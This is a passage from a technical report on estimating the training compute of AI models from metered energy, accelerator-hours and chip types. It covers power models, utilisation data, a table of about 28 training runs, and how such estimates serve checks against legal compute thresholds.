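| Llama 2 13B | 7.92 | 990 | 1.41 | 62 | 93% |
| Stress test of GPUs and processors | 8.43 | 1,054 | 1.51 | 10.5 | 100% |

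All three training jobs were well within the assumed limits of half to twice the GPU rating. The factor of 1.82 that Epoch AI uses to estimate peak demand equals the server's 10.2-kilowatt rating divided by the combined rating of its eight GPUs. Since even the stress test stayed well below the server's rating, the factor is better suited to planning for the highest possible load than to estimating a run's average power.

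The two ResNet jobs required the same arithmetic, because each passed the same 50,000 images through the model 200 times. The job with small batches took 26.8 hours instead of 5.3 and used four times as much energy. Its average power was only 20% lower, so the GPUs used most of the extra energy while waiting.

Neither job came close to the assumed minimum utilisation of 20%. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.83 × 10¹² FLOP for each step with 4,096 images, or about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the whole job. When the chip is known, the estimated range for 30 kilowatt-hours starts at 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 2,000 times higher. The reported count assumes the images kept their original size of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging them to the usual 224 by 224 would multiply the count by 49, but it would still be far below the range. This was a tiny job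 on a very large machine, and no company would train a major model this way. But the GPUs were busy 77% of the time while doing almost none of the arithmetic they were capable of.

### A statistical model of server power

Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven data with Sustainable Metal Cloud's benchmark submissions, for a total of 116,646 power readings from nine workloads. They weighted the readings so that each workload counted equally, and fitted this formula for a server's average power:

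power = 1.86 kW + β × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

The 1.86 kilowatts is the idle power measured at Brookhaven, x is the number of FLOP each server performs in one training step, and β is 6.89 kilowatts for language models and 6.28 kilowatts for image models. The logarithm appears to be base 10, since the natural logarithm would give predictions well above most of the measurements.

Newkirk and colleagues report that the formula's energy estimates have an average error of about 11% for the workloads used to fit it and 5.4% for four others. Multiplying the running time by the GPUs' rated power gives an average error of 27%, and using the server's rated power gives 37%. Recalculating the errors from the average powers listed in the study gives about 7% for the formula, 16% for the GPU rating and 54% for the server rating. The formula has the smallest error in both sets of figures, but the size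 of its advantage is uncertain.

The formula can't be used in reverse to estimate compute from power. Its variable is work per step, not work per second, so a server that took twice as long over each step would have the same predicted power. Because the formula uses a logarithm, ten times as much work per step raises predicted power by only about 1%. The study's table seems to contain an example. It lists 6.03 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per step for the Brookhaven Llama job, while the study's method gives 6.03 × 10¹⁶ for batches of 128 sequences with 4,096 tokens each. This hundredfold difference changes the predicted power by only 2%.

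For the four language-model workloads in the fit, assuming seven kilowatts per server would give an average error of 10%, compared with 9% for the formula. Their measured averages ranged from 5.9 to 7.8 kilowatts, a factor of 1.3. An outsider estimating an H100 run could use this factor in place of the factor of 4 for unknown power. This would narrow the range for a known chip from a factor of 12 to about 4. A badly run job could still fall outside the measured range. Newkirk and colleagues left the small-batch ResNet job out of the final fit because its GPUs were so often waiting.

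### Whether power rises with utilisation

Arithmetic accounts for only part of a chip's power, so a chip can draw a lot of power while doing little arithmetic. *TokenJoule* (2026), a model of GPU energy use, estimates that one FLOP of 16-bit matrix arithmetic on an A100 takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The arithmetic would therefore need 218 watts at peak speed and about 66 watts at 30% utilisation. Fetching one byte from the GPU's main memory takes as much energy as 150 such operations, and doing this at the memory's full speed would need another 214 watts.

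Four experiments show how far power and speed move together:

| Chip | What changed | Change in speed per GPU | Change in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (whole server) | ResNet batch cut from 4,096 to 512 images | −80% | −20% |
| A100 (GPU only) | Batch cut from 128 sequences to 1 | About −99% | −38% |
| H100 (GPU only) | Cluster enlarged from 128 to 2,048 GPUs | −37% | −6% |
| H200 (GPU only) | Power limit lowered, typical dense model | About −24% | −30% |

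Enskat and Wiesner made almost 3,000 short training runs on single GPUs of six types for *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026). For each type, they fitted a straight line relating power to utilisation, with average errors between 3.5% and 14%. On the A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts, but the line starts far above zero watts. The A100 averaged 189 watts at 0.4% utilisation and 307 watts at 28%.

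For *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on clusters of different sizes, keeping the work per GPU constant. As the cluster grew, the GPUs spent more time waiting for data from one another, but the power each one drew fell only from 658 to 620 watts. In a separate test with a fixed total batch size, utilisation dropped from 40% on 16 GPUs to under 15% on 256, below the assumed minimum.

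The H200 experiment was designed with the grid in mind, since data centers that can reduce their power for a few hours put less strain on it. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 training runs with power limits from 200 to 700 watts per GPU. In every job, speed fell by a smaller percentage than power. For a typical dense model, a 30% cut in power would mean about 9% more computation per joule. The gain would be about 22% for fine-tuning a mixture of experts, because lower limits slow the arithmetic but leave memory speed almost unchanged.

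These GPU-only figures come from sensors built into the chips. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) cautions that the sensors on the A100 and H100 sample only part of the running time. Enskat and Wiesner checked the sensors of two other GPU types against external meters and found that the readings were almost perfectly correlated.

How closely a chip's power draw tracks its speed depends on why the chip is slow. Power and speed fall by nearly the same proportion when the operator lowers the chip's power limit, but speed falls much more than power when the chip is waiting for data. Low utilisation in large training runs often comes from waiting, so an outsider can't assume that power closely tracks speed in those runs.

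### How much this narrows the range

The chip-known range lets power vary by a factor of 4 and utilisation by a factor of 3, as if they were unrelated. Let m be the factor by which power rises when utilisation triples from 20% to 60%. FLOP per joule then rises by only 3 ÷ m. If the limits on power stay the same, differences between servers can account for only 4 ÷ m, because the rest of the variation comes from utilisation. The width becomes

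(4 ÷ m) × (3 ÷ m) = 12 ÷ m²

A straight line through the two A100 averages gives 272 watts at 20% utilisation and reaches the chip's 400-watt rating at about 50%. If power stays at 400 watts above that level, m is about 1.5 and the width is 5.6. The line extends beyond the measurements, since average utilisation with the largest batches was only 28%. The H100 cluster experiment implies a much smaller m, about 1.15, assuming that each further change in speed has a proportionate effect on power. The width is then about 9, and the two ResNet jobs give nearly the same result.

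Treating power and utilisation as unrelated therefore overstates the width by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. The lower value is safer for large clusters, where waiting is common. Using measured power for the specific type of server would help more, reducing the width to about 4 by itself. Also applying the weaker correlation would reduce it to about 3, as narrow as the hours-known range.

### A metered run without a compute figure

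Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, metered a much larger job on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They trained a language model with 6.1 billion parameters on 256 A100s for eight days, and the GPUs used 13.8 megawatt-hours:

13,812 kWh ÷ (256 GPUs × 192 hours) = 0.281 kW per GPU

This is 70% of the A100's 400-watt rating. The figure excludes CPUs, memory, fans and cooling, so it is not comparable with the measurements of BLOOM's servers. Multiplying the GPU-hours by rated power, as Meta did for Llama, would have overestimated the GPUs' energy by 42%.

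The researchers stopped at about 13% of the planned training time and estimate that a full run would have used 103.5 megawatt-hours. They don't report the number of tokens, so we can use the run to test assumptions about power but not about compute. Utilisation was probably low, judging by the GPU-hours. At 20% utilisation, the GPUs would have performed 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in the partial run, enough to train this model on 300 billion tokens, which is as many as OpenAI used for all of GPT-3's training.

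GPU power can fall below half the rating, as the smaller jobs in the same study show. A small version of the language model BERT used 37.3 kilowatt-hours on eight V100s in 36 hours. That is 130 watts per GPU, or 43% of the rating. In a separate test on an older machine, the GPU accounted for 74% of the power drawn by the GPU, processors and memory together. If the same share applied to the V100 server, its system power would have been about 175 watts per GPU, or 58% of the rating, just inside the assumed limits.

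### Estimating FLOP from GPU power

In 2026, a researcher built software that estimates the FLOP of a training job from measurements of the hardware, without seeing the job's code. The first version ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small Nvidia GPU and a maximum power of 25 watts. The second ran on two V100s connected by Nvidia's NVLink. The formula for the V100s was

trillions of FLOP = (E − a × M − b × L − c × t) ÷ d

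Here E is the energy the GPUs used beyond their idle consumption, M is the data moved between the GPUs and their memory, L is the data sent between the two GPUs, and t is the job's duration. The software measured or estimated these four quantities during each job. The constants a and b are the energy needed to move a terabyte, c is a fixed overhead power, and d is the energy needed for a trillion FLOP. The researcher fitted these four constants beforehand on jobs whose FLOP were known. The Jetson version had no term for data sent between GPUs.

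The true FLOP count came from the shapes of the tensors, the tables of numbers that a model multiplies. Multiplying a table with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns takes about 2 × m × k × n FLOP. A program recorded every such multiplication and added up the FLOP. The count did not depend on power or running time, so it provided an independent check on the estimates.

The researcher discarded five of the 26 Jetson configurations because they kept the GPU busy less than 80% of the time. For each of 200 random splits, the researcher calibrated the software on 14 of the remaining 21 configurations and tested it on the other seven. The average error was 4.5%, but 59% of the splits included at least one job with an error above 10%.

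For the V100s, the researcher kept 88 of 91 configurations and ran each ten times. The configurations differed in number of layers (3 to 32), layer width, text length and batch size. The researcher used two thirds of them for calibration and one third for testing, again with 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error on new configurations |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with power, memory traffic and link traffic | 15.1% |
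| Linear formula with power and memory traffic | 15.1% |
| Linear formula with power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all the measurements | 10.4% |

Adding memory and link traffic made the linear formula slightly worse, possibly because the memory sensor shows only how often the memory is active, so the software had to infer the amount of data. The neural network did better with the same signals, perhaps because it could represent more complicated relationships between them.

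All the jobs ran for roughly the same time, so differences in FLOP had to appear mainly as differences in power. A median error of 12.9% therefore means power and speed rose together quite closely on this machine, at least for jobs that kept the GPUs busy. Accuracy fell when the researcher designed workloads to mislead the software.

### Why the laboratory errors are so small

A median error of 12.9% in either direction corresponds to a width of 1.3, compared with 12 for the chip-known range. This comparison overstates the laboratory result's advantage, because half of the errors were larger than the median and the original three-input formula was off by more than 20% for many configurations, whereas the chip-known range is meant to contain nearly every serious training run. Even so, the difference is large, and most of it comes from knowing more about the machine and the job.

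Calibration on the same two GPUs matters most, because it replaces the assumed limits on power and utilisation with a measured relationship between energy and FLOP. The power readings covered only the GPU boards, so there was no need to estimate the power used by processors and fans or to correct for cooling. The jobs were short and had none of the hardware failures that interrupted BLOOM and OPT. Every V100 job used 16-bit arithmetic, whereas an outsider often has to guess the format. The energy and FLOP figures covered exactly the same work, unlike many published figures.

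Enskat and Wiesner's power predictions were typically off by about 10% when they used one line for each type of GPU. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, although they measured this error on the same runs they used for the fit.

An inspector could calibrate the hardware in a real data center too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests multiplying the chips' measured power by their energy efficiency. The paper warns that this efficiency depends on temperature, cooling and wear, and therefore calls for reference measurements. Temperature may be a minor problem, since Meta saw training speed vary by only 1% to 2% over the day while training Llama 3.

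Cluster size can cause a much larger error. In Fernandez and colleagues' experiment, each GPU did 37% less work in a cluster of 2,048 H100s than in one of 128, while drawing almost the same power. An inspector who calibrated on the smaller cluster would therefore overestimate the larger one's compute by about 50%. To avoid this error, the reference jobs would have to run on the same cluster as the inspected run, with a similar number of GPUs and the same number format. The operator would have to set aside time on the whole cluster for them.

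## The cases side by side: how wide the ranges are and how often they hold

Developers and researchers have published enough about 28 training runs to compare useful compute with energy, accelerator-hours or both. The table leaves out the MLPerf tasks and laboratory jobs, which were short and mostly lack a published token count.

Energy means the energy used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling. "Measured" power comes from readings of the chips or servers, and "assumed" power comes from the chip's rating, another run or a guess. Compute is calculated either from parameters and tokens ("tokens") or from chip-hours multiplied by a speed ("chip time"). The last column gives the result for the chip-known range, then the hours-known range, with a dash where an input is missing. The ranges and efficiencies were calculated for this report from the published inputs.

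| Run | MWh | Power; compute | Useful FLOP | Utilisation | FLOP per joule (10¹¹) | Chip-known range (FLOP) | Hours-known range (FLOP) | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | 6.8 | Measured; chip time | 2.91 × 10²¹ | 54% | 1.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ to 4.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ to 3.2 × 10²¹ | Yes, yes |
| T5 | 77 | Measured; tokens | 3.30 × 10²² | 30% | 1.2 | 7.5 × 10²¹ to 9.0 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²² | Yes, yes |
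| Meena | 213 | Measured; chip time | 1.12 × 10²³ | 34% | 1.5 | 2.1 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²² to 2.0 × 10²³ | Yes, yes |
| GShard-600B | 22 | Measured; chip time | 1.33 × 10²² | 39% | 1.7 | 2.2 × 10²¹ to 2.6 × 10²² | 6.7 × 10²¹ to 2.0 × 10²² | Yes, yes |
| Switch Transformer | 163 | Measured; chip time | 8.22 × 10²² | 28% | 1.4 | 1.6 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²² to 1.8 × 10²³ | Yes, yes |
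| GPT-3 | 1,170 | Measured; tokens | 3.14 × 10²³ | 20% | 0.75 | 1.8 × 10²³ to 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²³ to 9.6 × 10²³ | Yes, no |
| GLaM | 411 | Measured; tokens | 3.4 × 10²³ | 27% | 2.3 | – | 2.5 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³ | –, yes |
| LaMDA | 410 | Assumed; chip time | 3.55 × 10²³ | 57% | 2.4 | 4.0 × 10²² to 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²³ | Yes, yes |
| PaLM | 3,180 | Measured; tokens | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 2.2 | – | 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 5.0 × 10²⁴ | –, yes |
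| OPT-175B | 600 | Assumed; tokens | 3.15 × 10²³ | 19% | 1.5 | 1.7 × 10²³ to 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²³ to 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes, no |
| BLOOM | 470 | Measured; tokens | 3.87 × 10²³ | 32% | 2.3 | 1.3 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ to 7.3 × 10²³ | Yes, yes |
| LLaMA-65B | 409 | Assumed; tokens | 5.5 × 10²³ | 48% | 3.7 | 1.1 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²³ to 6.9 × 10²³ | Yes, yes |
| Llama 2 70B | 688 | Assumed; tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | 43% | 3.4 | 1.9 × 10²³ to 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, yes |
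| Olmo 7B | 135 | Measured; tokens | 1.02 × 10²³ | – | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²² to 4.5 × 10²³ | – | Yes, – |
| Olmo 7B twin | 104 | Measured; tokens | 8.3 × 10²² | – | 2.2 | 2.9 × 10²² to 3.5 × 10²³ | – | Yes, – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,022 | Assumed; tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14% | 2.0 | 5.2 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes, no |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4,900 | Assumed; tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 3.6 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes, yes |
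| Llama 3.1 405B | 21,588 | Assumed; tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% | 4.9 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes, yes |
| Olmo 1B | 25 | Measured; tokens | 1.8 × 10²² | – | 2.0 | 1.3 × 10²² to 1.5 × 10²³ | – | Yes, – |
| Olmo 2 7B | 131 | Measured; tokens | 1.7 × 10²³ | – | 3.6 | 6.7 × 10²² to 8.0 × 10²³ | – | Yes, – |
| Olmo 2 13B | 257 | Measured; tokens | 4.4 × 10²³ | – | 4.7 | 1.3 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ | – | Yes, – |
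| OLMoE | 45 | Measured; tokens | 3.0 × 10²² | – | 1.9 | 2.3 × 10²² to 2.7 × 10²³ | – | Yes, – |
| Lucie 7B | 430 | Measured; tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6% | 0.8 | 2.2 × 10²³ to 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No, no |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3,500 | Assumed; tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 23% | 3.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵ | Yes, yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,666 | Assumed; tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 26% | 3.7 | 8.5 × 10²³ to 1.02 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 5.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes, yes |
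| Apertus 70B | 4,950 | Assumed; tokens | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 32% | 3.8 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes, yes |
| Olmo 3 7B | 253 | Measured; tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 30% | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ to 5.0 × 10²³ | Yes, yes |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,186 | Measured; tokens | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 31% | 2.7 | 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²³ to 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, yes |

A few rows depend on a choice of inputs. OPT's row uses the 63 calendar days of the run, and the Llama 4 rows use the 16-bit peak. Apertus's energy covers 90 days, while its utilisation comes from the six million GPU-hours that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report. Lucie's row uses 3.1 trillion tokens, but Léobet and colleagues give a corpus of about 2.3 trillion, which would put its utilisation nearer 5%. GLaM and PaLM have no chip-known range because their figures include measured power but no rating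 for the TPU v4.

### How often the ranges hold

Useful compute lies inside the chip-known range for 25 of 26 runs and inside the hours-known range for 18 of 22. These rates overstate the method's accuracy, because many developers calculated energy and compute from the same chip-hours.

No run fully meets the conditions for a fair test, because nobody metered a whole training run with equipment covering exactly that run. Eleven runs (T5, BLOOM, Lucie and the eight Olmo models) meet a looser standard for testing the chip-known range, which requires measured power, compute calculated from tokens, and an energy figure not derived from the compute. All but Lucie fall inside the range. For the Olmo models before Olmo 3, though, the energy figure probably covers only the GPUs. Adding the rest of the server to the H100 models, with the factor of 1.74 that the Olmo 3 developers used, would push Olmo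 1B and OLMoE just below the range and leave 8 of the 11 runs inside.

A run can test the hours-known range only if its hours were not derived from the token count, the FLOP total or the energy. Thirteen runs appear to qualify: T5, PaLM, OPT, BLOOM, Llama 2 70B, the three Llama 3.1 models, the two Llama 4 models, Lucie and the two Olmo 3 models. Ten of them fall inside the range. OPT, Llama 3.1 8B and Lucie fall below it, though OPT would be inside if its run took 56 days.

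A high hit rate means little if wrong figures would also have passed. The table below shows both tests repeated on the same runs with every declared figure halved or doubled.

| Declared compute | Inside chip-known range (11 runs) | Inside hours-known range (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 6 | 1 |
| Double | 11 | 5 |

An inspector who knew the energy used and the chip's name would have accepted every figure at twice its published value, which makes this a poor test. The hours-known range does much better, and would have caught 12 of 13 developers if they had declared half the published value. Four of the doubled figures rejected in the last row exceed the top of the range by less than 3%.

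Every published figure that falls outside a range falls below it. Small models, unreliable clusters and later training stages all lower utilisation, and Beam's 18% on B300 chips suggests that unfamiliar hardware does too. *EngGPT2* reports 21% for pre-training, 14% for training on long texts and 8% for mid-training. Lowering the minimum from 20% to 10% would bring 12 of the 13 runs inside the hours-known range, but would double the range's width to a factor of 6.

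So far, none of the 13 runs has clearly exceeded the top of the range, which matters more than the bottom to an inspector looking for undeclared compute. LaMDA may be an exception, because the token count in its paper implies far more compute than the total that Thoppilan and colleagues state. Even in a random sample of 13, finding none above the top would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about a fifth of all runs exceeding it. This sample is not random, since most of the runs come from developers that favour openness.

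### Why FLOP per joule varies so much

Useful FLOP per joule ranges from 0.75 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 to 4.9 × 10¹¹ for Llama 3.1 405B, a factor of 6.6. Rearranging the formula for training compute separates the causes:

FLOP per joule = (peak FLOP/s ÷ rated power) × utilisation ÷ (system power ÷ rated power)

The first bracket in the formula depends only on the chip. The factors below come from applying the formula to pairs of runs whose energy figures cover whole servers, or at least the modules that hold the chips.

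| Comparison | Change in FLOP per joule | From the chip | From utilisation | From power relative to rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to BLOOM | × 3.1 | × 1.9 | × 1.6 | × 1.0 |
| BLOOM to Olmo 3 32B | × 1.2 | × 1.8 | × 1.0 | × 0.7 |
| GPT-3 to Apertus | × 5.1 | × 3.4 | × 1.1 | × 1.4 |

The chip matters most across generations. On its data sheet the H100 does 3.4 times as many operations per joule as the V100 that OpenAI used, and this explains most of the gap between GPT-3 and Apertus. (The comparison uses Apertus's 90-day estimate, at which utilisation was 21%.)

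Utilisation rose between GPT-3 and BLOOM and then stayed about the same. The median for the 13 runs with independent hours is 30%, and the runs from 2025 are close to it. In the middle row, Olmo 3's newer chip should have nearly doubled BLOOM's efficiency, but its estimated whole-server power was 1.6 times the GPU's rating, compared with 1.1 for BLOOM and 1.4 for the Brookhaven server.

Part of the spread arises because the energy figures don't all count the same equipment. Llama 3.1 405B has the highest FLOP per joule because Meta's formula leaves out the rest of the server. At 1,000 to 1,300 watts per GPU, its figure falls to between 2.6 and 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Olmo 2 13B's developers metered only the GPUs, and applying the factor of 1.74 lowers its figure from 4.7 to 2.7 × 10¹¹. These adjustments bring the H100 runs close to Olmo 3 and remove much of the apparent variation among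 them.

Counting the whole project instead of only the final run changes the result further. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, a 90% interval based partly on GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM. The whole BLOOM project used 2.7 times the energy of its final run. The whole Olmo 3 project used 5.6 times the GPU-hours of its final runs, which is above that interval. If an inspector knows a project's total electricity use but has no list of its jobs, the resulting uncertainty is therefore about as large as the uncertainty from the chip.

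### Limits set from early runs only

These hit rates may be too favorable, because the limits of 20% and 60% were chosen when many of these runs were already public. One way to check is to set the limits from the evidence available in 2021 and see how often the resulting ranges hold for later runs.

By the end of that year, Patterson and colleagues had published figures for the five Google projects and GPT-3. Across these six cases, system power ran from 0.54 to 1.10 times the chip's rating, and utilisation from 19.7% to 54%. GLaM's 27% falls within that utilisation range. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reported up to 163 trillion FLOP/s per A100, or 52% of peak, with recomputation included, so a careful outsider would have had little reason to assume utilisation much above 54%.

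Of the 13 runs with independent hours, all but T5 came later. Nine of those 12 fall between 19.7% and 54%, and the same nine fall between 20% and 60%, so the objection doesn't change the result for runs with known hours. But the result does depend on how inefficient GPT-3 happened to be. Without that run, the lower limit would have been 27%, and Llama 3.1 70B and both Llama 4 models would also have fallen outside the range.

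Power limits from 2021 hold less often. When the chip is known, combining them with the early utilisation limits gives a range from 0.18 R to 0.99 R, where R is the compute at peak speed and rated power. This range spans a factor of 5.5 instead of 12. It contains seven of the ten later runs with measured power, compared with nine for the wider limits. Adding the server's share to the earlier H100 models reduces the seven to six. The V100 servers of 2020 drew only a tenth more than their chips' rating, so nobody could have learned from them how much more H100 servers would draw.

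Single estimates from that period were fairly accurate. The BLOOM team budgeted for 100 trillion useful FLOP/s per A100, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). The run averaged 99 trillion. In an early guide to estimating compute, which cites LaMDA as a recent result, Epoch AI suggested 30% utilisation for large language models, the same as the median found here. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) compared chip-hours with FLOP across Epoch AI's database and fitted a ratio of about 27%. That database probably includes some of the same runs, so this agreement is only partly independent.

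### DeepSeek-V3 as a further check

The Chinese company DeepSeek published GPU-hours but no energy for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts from December 2024. Its technical report gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed and slower links between chips. With 37 billion active parameters,

useful compute ≈ 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

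DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, so either peak is defensible:

| Peak used | Hours-known range (FLOP) | Utilisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 trillion FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10²⁴ to 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 35% | Inside |
| 8-bit, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.14 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 13% below the bottom |

As with Llama 4, the result depends on the number format, and the 16-bit peak fits better even though the training was mostly 8-bit. The pass is also weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek may have calculated its GPU-hours by multiplying the token count by a typical speed. It reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly the reported total of 2.664 million GPU-hours. The tallies above therefore leave out DeepSeek-V3.

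Planners can badly overestimate a GPU's useful throughput by applying an ordinary utilisation rate to its 8-bit peak. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assumes 2,000 trillion FLOP/s for an H100 and 55.2% utilisation, or 1,104 trillion useful FLOP/s. DeepSeek's chips averaged 343 trillion. A government that budgeted on the higher figure would need about three times as many GPUs as planned.

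### When the chip is unknown

All the ranges so far assume that the inspector knows which chip the developer used. If the inspector doesn't know, the width grows by the ratio of efficiency between the most and least efficient chips the developer could have used.

In 2020 a developer might have trained on P100s, TPUs or V100s. Their data-sheet efficiency ranged from 0.63 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule for the P100 to 4.2 × 10¹¹ for the V100, a factor of 6.6. Including the A100, which Nvidia launched that year, raises the factor to 12.3.

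For 2026, a short list of chips would be the A100, H100 and B200, which peak at 7.8, 14.1 and 22.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule at 16 bits. The highest figure is only 2.9 times the lowest, because the oldest chips have dropped out of serious use. But NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, using a 4-bit recipe, which quadruples the B200's peak speed compared with 16 bits. An inspector who can't rule this out has to allow for a factor of 11.5 between an A100 at 16 bits and a B200 at 4 bits.

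| What the outsider knows | Width |
|---|---|
| Energy and PUE, 2020, P100 to V100 | 79 |
| Energy and PUE, 2020, A100 also possible | 148 |
| Energy and PUE, 2026, A100 to B200, 16-bit training | 35 |
| Energy and PUE, 2026, A100 to B200, any format | 138 |
| Energy, PUE, chip and format | 12 |
| The same, with measured power for that type of server | About 4 |
| Accelerator-hours, chip and format | 3 |

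The width of 138 is probably too large, because it allows for 60% of the 4-bit peak, while Llama 4 Behemoth stayed below 20% of the peak even at 8 bits. However, the list leaves out TPUs and Chinese chips, which could widen the range.

Accelerator-hours help little without the chip's name, since a B200 has 7.2 times the 16-bit speed of an A100, so the range has a width of 22. Adding energy helps because the average power per accelerator is often enough to distinguish chip generations. It was about 450 watts for BLOOM's A100 servers and 990 watts for Brookhaven's H100 server. Calibrating on the inspected machine narrows the estimate further, to errors of 10% to 15% in the laboratory.

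### What a legal threshold demands

A regulator doesn't need to know a run's compute exactly, only whether it is above or below the threshold, which for the EU is 10²⁵ FLOP. Energy settles the matter when the whole range lies on one side. For the chip-known range, this means 1.2 R below the threshold or 0.1 R above it:

| Hardware | Under 10²⁵ FLOP if energy is below | Over 10²⁵ FLOP if energy is above |
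|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1,640 MWh | 19,700 MWh |
| B200, 16-bit | 1,030 MWh | 12,300 MWh |
| B200, format unknown | 260 MWh | 12,300 MWh |
| A100 to B200, format unknown | 260 MWh | 35,600 MWh |

For a 90-day run on H100s, the undecided zone covers power draws of about 0.8 to 9 megawatts at the equipment. For an inspector who doesn't trust the 60% limit on utilisation, the zone would start at 980 megawatt-hours, because above that the upper bound on compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

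How far a run must be from the threshold for its whole estimated range to fall on one side depends on the run's efficiency. The median run with measured power did 0.25 R, so the top of its range is 4.8 times its real compute and the bottom is 0.4 times. The whole range is below the threshold if the run used less than 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and above it if the run used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. In the worst case within the assumed limits, a run must be a factor of 12 below or above the threshold. If compute is estimated from accelerator-hours instead, a run at 30% utilisation must be below 5 × 10²⁴ or above 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the worst case is a factor of 3.

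Of the 26 runs whose range was calculated with the chip known, 21 are entirely below 10²⁵ FLOP and one, Llama 3.1 405B, is entirely above, although its energy figure is calculated. The ranges for Llama 3.1 70B, both Llama 4 models and Apertus include the threshold, so the method can't classify them. It works for most of these runs mainly because most of them are small. If Sacks is right that the largest models of 2026 took roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, electricity alone would probably place them above both the EU threshold and the 10²⁶ threshold of California and New York. The method has trouble with runs near a threshold, and a developer with a reason to stay just under one will produce such runs.

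Checking a declared compute figure is harder than sorting runs by size, because no range based on published energy or hours is as narrow as the 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines (2025). A single estimate, made by multiplying the hours by peak speed and Epoch AI's 30% utilization figure, falls within that margin for 8 of the 12 later runs with independent hours. That would be reliable enough for an initial check but far too unreliable to justify a fine.

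The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation for runs on A100s and H100s. That assumption would give an estimate accurate to within 30% for only one of the 13 runs, Llama 2 70B. For the median run, it would overstate compute by two thirds. Developers know their own utilisation, but an official who applied 50% to a developer's GPU hours would suspect honest companies of under-reporting their compute.

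The simplest way to narrow the ranges is to ask developers for the GPU-hours, the chip and the number format. Those three facts would reduce the width from as much as 138 to 3, and a meter reading could then be used to check the hours. The same guidelines state that from August 2, 2026 the Commission can request information from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Grok 4 and the shortage of usable disclosures

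The best-known energy figure for a recent leading model cannot test anything. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours. It started from an estimated 246 million H100-hours, inferred from what xAI had said about Grok 3 and about the increase in scale, and multiplied:

246 million hours × 700 W × 2.03 × 0.75 × 1.2 = 315 GWh

The 2.03 covers the rest of the hardware, the 0.75 converts peak power to average power, and the 1.2 is the PUE. Epoch AI rounds the result to 310 and warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

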